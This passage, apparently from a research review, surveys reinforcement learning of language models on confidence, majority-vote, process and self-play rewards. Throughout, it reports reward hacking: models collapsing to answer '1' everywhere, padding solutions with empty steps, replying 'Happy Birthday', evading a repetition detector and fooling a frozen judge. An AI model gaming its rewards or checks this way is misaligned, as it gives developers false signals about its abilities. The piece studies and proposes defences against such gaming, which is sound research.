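| 9 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The vote makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely. If the next four attempts give 15, 15, 15 and 12, the right answer, 12, has an advantage of −1.73, so the update pushes against it harder. Once all four attempts give 15, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that under a majority reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer tends to 1, whether or not it is right. Self-certainty and low entropy can have the same effect if the model writes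 its wrong answers more confidently than its right ones.

The method can work because the model's most common answer is often right even when many of its single attempts are wrong. If the correct answer is 12, and the model gives it in 40 per cent of its attempts and scatters the rest over many wrong answers, 12 will win almost every vote. Training can then raise the model's accuracy on that question from 40 per cent towards 100.

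Zuo and colleagues argue that the reward is useful even when the vote is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American school competition. At the start, the majority answer was right for only 37 per cent of questions, but 92 per cent of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly received no reward.

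This figure makes the signal look better than it is. The untrained model answered correctly in only about 13 per cent of its attempts, so giving every answer a reward of zero would have been accurate about 87 per cent of the time and taught the model nothing. Whenever the majority answer is wrong, every rewarded answer is also wrong.

### How much scores rose

The table shows some of the main results, as percentages of correct answers. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

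| Reward | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Low entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| Low entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| Majority | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Majority | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| Majority | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 48.6 | 63.7 |

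Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.6 per cent on MATH-500 when trained with an answer key, only slightly more than when rewarded for self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues trained the self-certainty model only on mathematics, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent. The model trained with the answer key scored 8.5 per cent. The self-certainty model's gain depended on a penalty for moving away from the original model, and without the penalty it scored 8.1 per cent.

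Some of the other gains come from practising on the test. Zuo and colleagues trained on the questions they tested, although scores on other tests also rose. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the test questions too, except for GSM8K, a set of school word problems with separate training questions. They also tried rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format. This format reward did slightly better than the low-entropy reward on GSM8K for three of their six models, but the low-entropy reward usually did better on the harder tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, reached only 77.4 per cent on MATH-500 with the format reward.

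### Early gains, then decline

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several Qwen models with self-certainty and two kinds of entropy reward. For most base models, which have not yet had training in following instructions, scores rose for about 20 steps and then fell, eventually below where they had started. They analysed Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH-500 to find out why:

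| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

After the first 20 steps, the model solved two fewer problems than at the start. Its score still rose by 28 questions on a test that counts only answers in the right format, so the whole gain came from formatting. Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, which doesn't match their breakdown, so they appear to have swapped the right and wrong answers in one place. Whichever total is correct, the model got worse after step 20.

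Their explanation is that the model goes from too little confidence to too much. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" tend to appear where the model is uncertain what to write next, so a reward for certainty discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. At first this cuts out rambling, so the model reaches an answer before it runs out of space. Later the model settles on its first idea without checking it. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test whether restoring such words would restore accuracy.

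The effect also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge of mathematics. When they blended a base model with its instruction-trained version in different proportions, the blends gained from training if they began with high entropy but gained little if they began with low entropy. Prabhudesai and colleagues, by contrast, got all their gains from instruction-trained models, though mostly on questions the models had trained on.

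Zhao and colleagues report no such decline for Qwen2.5-3B trained with self-certainty as the reward, even after two passes through the same 7,500 problems. Small differences in settings may explain the disagreement. In one of their tests, training a larger model was stable, but with updates three times as large, the model improved briefly and then got worse.

### Collapse to one answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the majority reward for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, mostly from a website that prepares students for competitions. At each step the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. At first, its accuracy on three other sets of problems rose about as fast as it did when the reward came from an answer key. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the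 reward suddenly jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every question with "1" and some unrelated words.

Answering "1" every time earns the maximum reward, because all the attempts agree. This is the language-model version of the dark room, and it closely resembles what the prediction-seeking agent does when it sets its delusion box to show only zeros. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

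A model can collapse this way while it can still solve the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science questions with a majority reward. At step 846, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and earned the full reward both times.

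When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, accuracy did not collapse. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each question, after which the rewards are all equal and the updates stop, as in the example with 15. This may be why TTRL looked stable on small tests. In a large set, the model keeps reaching questions it hasn't settled, and giving them all the same answer becomes the easiest way to raise the reward.

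### Frozen and updated judges

Self-certainty is calculated from a model's probabilities, which can come from a frozen copy of the original model or from the current model, which changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues compared the two. When the frozen copy was used, the model learned after about 100 steps to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Its answers suddenly became longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current model was used.

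Updating the judge seems to have blocked one way of gaming the reward in one set-up, but Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that it prevents this kind of gaming is probably too strong. Zhang and colleagues also computed self-certainty with the current model, and their models still declined.

For majority votes, by contrast, Shafayat and colleagues found that training was much more stable when the votes were fixed in advance. They stored the original model's majority answer to each question and trained the model to match these answers. Accuracy was about as good as with new votes taken during training.

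The two results are compatible because a frozen judge leaves the model more ways to earn a reward than a fixed answer does. With a fixed answer, the model earns a reward only for matching it, so answering "1" to everything no longer works. A frozen judge scores any text, so the model can search for text that scores well for reasons unrelated to the problem. The model can't alter the fixed answers, but some of them are wrong, and it still earns a reward for repeating those mistakes.

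Other measures of confidence failed because of length. Zhao and colleagues tried rewarding the log-probability of the whole answer. Each extra token can only lower this number, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each (−10 bits) score higher than a hundred with a probability of 0.9 each (about −15 bits). The model's answers rapidly became shorter, and its accuracy fell sharply. When they divided the log-probability by the answer's length, a smaller model learned to write longer and longer answers, and training again broke down. When rewarded for low entropy, the same smaller model repeated a single character whatever the question.

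### Random rewards can raise scores too

A rise in scores doesn't show that a reward measures good reasoning. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse.

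Researchers disagree about what causes these gains. Qwen may have seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. Shao and colleagues instead think that clipping, a limit on how far each update can change the model, strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Others calculate that this effect is too small to explain the gains and attribute them to the strength of the model, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

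The starting score also matters. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to prompt wording, so an unsuitable prompt can make the untrained model look much weaker than it is. Prompts can also affect training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper concludes that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

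A confidence reward therefore has to beat a random reward on the same model. Prabhudesai and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average over five tests was 50.2 per cent before training. The average rose to 52.8 with random rewards and to the same figure with the format reward. It reached 55.5 with self-certainty, 55.9 with the majority reward and 57.7 with low entropy. About a third of the gain from low entropy thus needed no information about confidence, but the rest is evidence that confidence helped. (Low entropy's lead over the majority reward comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.)

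Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B improved when rewarded for self-certainty but got much worse with random rewards. Rewarding self-certainty also raised an OLMo-2 model's mathematics score from 30.2 to 37.2 per cent, almost the same score as training with an answer key. OLMo-2's training data are public, so anyone can check them for test questions. The large gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 are much weaker evidence that rewarding confidence helps, because random rewards also raised its score on that test.

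### Predicting and preventing collapse

Accuracy seems to collapse sooner on harder questions. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of DAPO problems where the original model's answers agreed with each other most often, and accuracy did not collapse in three passes through them. The reward quickly reached about 0.9, so the model had little to gain from gaming it. They warn that collapse could still happen with longer training.

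They also tested early stopping. A designer can hold back 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, along with the correct answers, and stop training when accuracy on those problems peaks. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test they tried, so a small held-out set was enough. This method again requires correct answers, though for far fewer problems.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that looks for warning signs without knowing the correct answers. For each question, it tracks the match rate (the share of votes for the leading answer) and the flip rate (how often the leading answer has recently changed). If 20 of 32 attempts agree, and the leader changed in 3 of the last 10 steps, the match rate is 0.625 and the flip rate is 0.3. The system uses such signs to decide when to intervene, before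 the right answer disappears. However, these two numbers alone can't distinguish steady agreement on a right answer from steady agreement on a wrong one.

An outside check can make that distinction. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence from a software tool to the vote, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. *Co-rewarding* (2025) relies on the model alone but also uses rephrased versions of each question. In its experiments, performance with ordinary majority voting declined sharply on three Qwen models but remained stable with the rephrased questions. Rephrasing should help when a mistake depends on the wording of a question, but less when the model makes the same mistake regardless of wording.

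Rewarding a model for both confidence and agreement with an answer key has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues weighted the two equally, Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse than with the answer key alone. When they trained it on self-certainty for one pass and on the answer key for another, it scored 67.2 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 64.4 per cent after two passes with the answer key. Confidence may be more useful as a reward early in training than throughout it.

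Researchers have not settled when confidence rewards work. In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) said the question "remains unsettled", and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) still left open whether self-certainty leads to lasting improvement. Most of the experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and problems with short answers, so they are a poor guide to larger systems or open-ended questions. They show that a confidence reward can bring out abilities a model already has, but they give little reason to trust it over a long training run unless the decision to stop is based on something other than the reward.

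### Confidence and fluency

Prabhudesai and colleagues compare their method to a student sitting an exam without help, who reworks an answer until she feels sure of it. This suggests an analogy with processing fluency in people. Fluency and a model's confidence are both level signals, and both come from the system doing the processing, not from the world. Each is often a fair guide to correctness but can also rise for irrelevant reasons, as when clear type raises a reader's fluency or an extra solved problem raises a frozen judge's confidence.

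The analogy is limited because fluency is a feeling and self-certainty is a calculated number. These experiments give no evidence that the model feels anything. Fluency also usually concerns something a person is taking in, while self-certainty concerns what the model is writing. The majority reward is even less like fluency because it measures agreement between separate attempts. A model could reach the same answer every time with low self-certainty about its wording at every step.

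The most important difference is how the signal changes the learner. An easy lecture may lead a student to misjudge what she knows, but the feeling of ease doesn't reshape her thinking so that everything seems easy. She may also get bored, or fail a test and change how she studies. A training program changes the model after every batch in whatever direction raises the reward, and it continues for hundreds of steps. The model can end up answering "1" to every question, which doesn't happen to people misled by fluency.

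## Language models rewarded for progress on steps and self-set problems

Developers also reward language models for progress. They may score each step of a solution by how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer, or reward a model for setting itself problems it can learn from. A model that answered "1" to everything would earn little, because it would make no progress. But measuring progress takes a lot of computation, so developers often use a score that takes less, and models have learned to raise that score without solving more problems.

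### The chance of success after each step

A reward based only on the final answer treats a solution with one slip the same as complete nonsense. A process reward model avoids this by scoring every step. Developers first trained such models on people's judgements of individual steps, then on cheaper automatic labels. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, report that the automatic versions had improved on final-answer scoring by only 1 to 2 per cent. They argue that a step's score should measure progress:

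progress of step h = Q_h − Q_{h−1}

Q_h is the chance of reaching the right answer from the end of step h. To estimate it, a model finishes the solution many times from that point, and a program checks each result against the answer key. Suppose the chance is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after step 1, 0.4 after step 2 and 0.9 after step 3.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Reward for the level | Reward for progress |
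|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The second step was a mistake, but it still earns 0.4 if the reward is for the level. The progress rewards add up to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, because the intermediate values cancel. If the model then restates its result and the chance stays at 0.9, the level total rises to 2.7 and the progress total stays at 0.7.

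Setlur and colleagues measure the chance of success with a separate model, called the prover. Using the model in training would add nothing, because a standard reinforcement learning update already credits each step with the difference it makes to the expected result. A very weak prover fails after any step and a very strong one succeeds after any step, so their results don't distinguish good steps from bad.

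Giving a prover several attempts and keeping the best makes it stronger. If a step raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance that at least one of four succeeds rises from 0.59 to 0.94, so the step earns a reward of 0.35. With 32 attempts, the chance was already above 0.999 before the step, so the step earns almost nothing. In the search experiments, four attempts worked best.

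When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded a strong prover's chance of solving the problem, rather than the change in that chance, models learned only to rephrase the question. Each rephrasing scored well because the prover could still solve the problem after it. The progress reward did much better. With two Gemma models, it raised accuracy more than 7 per cent above training with final-answer scores, and did so about six times faster. The smaller prover worked best for both models, even though they soon overtook it.

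The scores in these experiments came from a trained verifier, which estimates progress without finishing the solution each time. If such a verifier scores each step separately, its errors may not cancel. Suppose it wrongly predicts a gain of 0.02 whenever the model restates its result. A hundred restatements would then earn a total reward of 2, although the probability of success cannot rise by more than 1.

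Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, reward progress in models that reason at length before answering. They divide the reasoning into episodes, which end where the model changes course with a word such as "Wait". After an episode, they tell the model that time is up and check its best guess. The episode's reward is the change in the chance that this guess is right, and the final answer still earns its usual reward.

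More reasoning doesn't always bring progress. Qu and colleagues found that the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family did not rise steadily on problems with more than 40 episodes, and sometimes fell. Rewarding progress raised the average scores of two smaller models on five mathematics tests from 54.5 to 55.9 per cent and from 44.9 to 47.1. Rewarding only correct answers raised them to 55.0 and 46.0. Qu and colleagues correctly describe the gain from rewarding progress as two to three times larger, but the difference is only about one point. The reduction in length is more impressive, as the model needed about a fifth as many tokens as the original on AIME 2024.

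### Padding and repetition

Most process reward models score how good a step looks rather than how much it helps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, for the sum of its step scores as well as for correct answers. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing.

In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. Its total reward was 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps. As training went on, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. In the main training settings, a correct final answer added only 5 to the reward, which was too little to stop this.

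Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Their "Clip" method subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. This penalizes bad steps without rewarding good ones, which is the reverse of clipped progress. Their "Delta" method gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. However, the second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer.

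Delta uses differences between step scores but doesn't reward progress. Steps that score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 receive rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and 0, so the first step is rewarded because the second was worse. Delta works because the remaining rewards from any step before the last add up to that step's own score, so padding the solution later can't increase that total. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

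| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 |
| Answer key only | 30.58 |
| Answer key and summed step scores, after one pass | 11.16 |
| Answer key and Clip | 30.30 |
| Answer key and Delta | 30.68 |
| Answer key, Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The remedies prevented the damage, but the best of them did less than one point better than using the answer key alone. Some obvious alternatives were unreliable. For example, in tests on artificially padded solutions, a fixed penalty per step could still favour padding, because a filler step raises the total reward whenever it scores more than the penalty.

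### Taking the lowest score

One fatal mistake makes a solution wrong, however good its other steps are. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) therefore reward the lowest step score instead of the sum. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, the sum is 1.2 and the minimum is −0.5. Ten more steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 10.2 but leave the minimum unchanged. Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, and later steps get zero.

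With summed scores, training collapsed after only 25 updates. The process reward model tended to score planning higher than attempted solutions, which might contain errors, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. By update 80, its average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. Adding answer keys for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

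The minimum worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in three ways and report the best version saved during each run:

| Reward | Average over five tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer key for every problem | 48.3 |
| Minimum step score, no answer key | 49.3 |
| Minimum step score, with answer keys for 10% of problems | 53.3 |

The five scores in the middle row actually average 48.3, so the first two methods tied. Most of the third method's lead comes from one small test, AMC 2023, on which it scored 82.5 per cent and the others scored 60. Combining the two rewards also worked best on the two other models Cheng and colleagues trained, by 2 to 3 points. With step scores, models reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30 per cent of the updates needed without them.

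When trained without an answer key, the model still learned to game the minimum. At about update 270, its step scores rose while its accuracy fell sharply. It had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model scores each step without information about whether more follows, so it can't penalise a harmless opening for being the whole answer. Taking the minimum may also encourage very short answers, since each extra step could lower the score.

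Training stayed stable with answer keys for only 800 of the 8,000 problems. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores while training another model, it collapsed at update 365. The program that checked solutions looked only at the final answer, so it accepted a few long, repetitive solutions that ended in correct answers. Repetition took over within five updates. When the researchers treated repetitive solutions as wrong, the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

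Other research groups have reported similar failures. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps or wrote extremely few. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls reward hacking "structural, not incidental", because reward models receive only the text and can't verify the reasoning behind it. That is a fair description of models that score how a step looks, but it applies less to Qu and colleagues' method, which checks answers against a key.

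### Gains in the model's own belief

Reading off the probability that the model gives to the correct answer takes less computing than finishing a solution many times from every step. Wang and colleagues, in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, use this method for agents that search for information over several turns. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), each turn before the last earns the change in the model's probability for the correct answer, and the last turn earns the reward for the result. If a search raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.4, it earns 0.3.

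*CIGPO* (2026) measures the change with a frozen copy of the model, and uses logarithms:

Δ_t = log p_ref(y* | q, e_≤t) − log p_ref(y* | q, e_<t)

Here p_ref is the frozen copy's probability, y* is the correct answer, q is the question, and e is the evidence read so far. A frozen copy was easy to game when the reward was its general confidence. This reward instead uses the probability it assigns to one answer taken from a key, so extra text helps only if it increases that probability.

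Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, tested a similar reward in Twenty Questions, where an agent asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. The reward for each turn is

r_t = r_end + λ max(log b_t − log b_{t−1}, 0) + r_p

where b_t is the agent's belief in the secret word after turn t, r_end is the reward for the result of the game, λ (lambda) is a weight, and r_p contains penalties for long games, repeated questions and bad formatting. The agent never sees the word, but the training program has to know it to calculate b_t.

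The reward on belief is clipped so that falls are not penalised, and an agent could in theory earn more reward by repeatedly losing and regaining knowledge. If its belief alternated between 1 and 4 per cent, ten rises in a game of 20 turns would earn 13.9, compared with 1.39 for one lasting rise.

Auzina and colleagues don't report agents doing this. Their best weight, 0.1, would reduce the 13.9 to 1.39, and the penalties and the limit of 20 turns also make it less worthwhile. The trained agents asked fewer questions and repeated themselves less. Training collapsed when λ was 0.5 or more. Signed progress, which also counts losses, is safer in theory, but it worked less well here than clipped progress and made training less stable, because large negative values could swamp the reward for winning.

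On secret words not used in training, the larger agent, with 4 billion parameters, found the word in 33.7 per cent of games, compared with 24.4 per cent for one trained with a standard method that rewards whole games. For the smaller agent, the figures were 24.8 and 16.5 per cent. Auzina and colleagues also replaced the model that answered the questions with each of two much larger ones. The larger agent still won 31.2 and 37.6 per cent of games, so it had not simply learned to exploit the quirks of one answerer.

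A simulator can provide an even firmer check if it can compute exactly which answers remain possible. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), the agent writes down its belief before each action, but the main reward depends on the exact belief, which the simulator can verify. The agent earns a reward for answering only once the evidence leaves a single possible answer. If a cup could still be in either of two places, naming one is premature, even if the guess is right.

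When there is no known answer, a designer can still reward changes in what the agent intends to do. *InfoPO* credits a turn when the user's feedback measurably changes the probabilities of the agent's next actions. This suits vague requests, where a good question can change the whole plan. Used alone, though, this reward would have the same weakness as information gain. An AI travel agent could ask a customer about her favourite colour, change its search based on the reply, and earn a reward even though the question didn't help her.

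### Problems a model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that writes its own training problems and solves them, without any data from people. A program that runs code checks each proposed problem and supplies the correct answer. For example, the model might write a short program and an input, then predict the output. It earns one reward for proposing the problem and another for solving it. R-Zero, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), also trains a reasoning model from "zero data".

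The reward for proposing a problem is meant to measure learnability:

learnability = expected skill after training on the problem − skill before

This is a true progress signal, but measuring it directly would mean training a copy of the model on every proposed problem. The solver's success rate, p, is a much cheaper substitute. One simple formula that uses it is

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Another is r = 1 − p, with a reward of zero if p is exactly 0 or 1. It favours the hardest problems that the solver can sometimes get right.

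Both formulas avoid problems that the solver always or never gets right, which would be useless for training because every attempt would earn the same reward. But both are level signals, so they can't show whether practice would help. The table compares them on five problems.

| Problem | Success rate | 1 − 2\|p − ½\| | 1 − p, or 0 at the extremes | Can practice help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum the solver has mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
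| A method it has half learned | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| The result of a coin toss | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Whether a scrambled number is even | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| The last digit of a scrambled number | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | No |

The coin toss is another version of the noisy television, and a code executor can detect it by running the program twice and rejecting the problem if the outputs differ. The scrambled number, a small version of the encryption device, is harder to detect. If a program mixes up the digits as thoroughly as a good cipher does, its output is the same every time, so the executor can mark answers correctly, but the solver can only guess. The executor doesn't check whether a problem is worth setting.

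### When the answer key is a vote

Problems written in ordinary language can also be ambiguous. Suppose a problem states that trains leave every hour from noon to three o'clock, and the solver must work out how many leave. The answer is four if a train leaves at three o'clock, but only three if the service has stopped by then. A solver that is unsure which reading is intended may give each answer half the time. The problem then looks as though it is at the edge of the solver's ability, but the solver can't learn which reading was intended by practicing more.

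Selecting problems that the solver gets right about half the time also concentrates such faults. Suppose a model proposes 900 sound problems and 100 ambiguous ones, and 10 per cent of the sound problems and 60 per cent of the ambiguous ones meet this criterion. The selected set then contains 90 sound problems and 60 ambiguous ones, which raises the ambiguous share from 10 to 40 per cent. If the solver then masters half of the selected sound problems, they drop out and the ambiguous share rises to 57 per cent. Unless the model keeps proposing enough new sound problems, the training set gets worse as the solver improves.

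Without an executor, a system may have to treat the solver's most common answer as correct. The measured success rate is then only the share of attempts that gave that answer. If half the attempts give the same wrong answer and the rest are divided, the first formula gives the problem full reward, and training reinforces the wrong answer.

A model rewarded this way learns to write questions on which the solver's answers disagree, which are the questions where the majority vote is least reliable. Majority rewards have already led to collapse on problems that people wrote, and letting the model choose the questions removes a safeguard.

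Recent systems extend self-play to tasks that are harder to check. *G-Zero* (2026) applies it to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) combines the roles of challenger, solver and judge. A judge can handle questions that no program could mark, but it may make the same mistakes as the solver, especially if the two are versions of one model, and would then approve those mistakes just as a vote does.

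The most direct remedy is to reward the learning gain itself. The designer could train the solver on a batch of the proposer's problems, test it on fixed questions before and after, and reward the proposer for the difference. Coin tosses and scrambled numbers would earn the proposer nothing on average. Mittal and Gupta used a similar method, with a sealed test, to choose among puzzle families, but it beat choosing at random by only a small margin.

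It is hard to credit a single problem for the solver's progress. On a test of 500 questions, one more correct answer raises the score by 0.2 percentage points, and training on one problem will seldom raise it even that much. The designer could reward whole batches instead, but then a worthless problem in a good batch would receive the same reward as the problems that taught the solver something.
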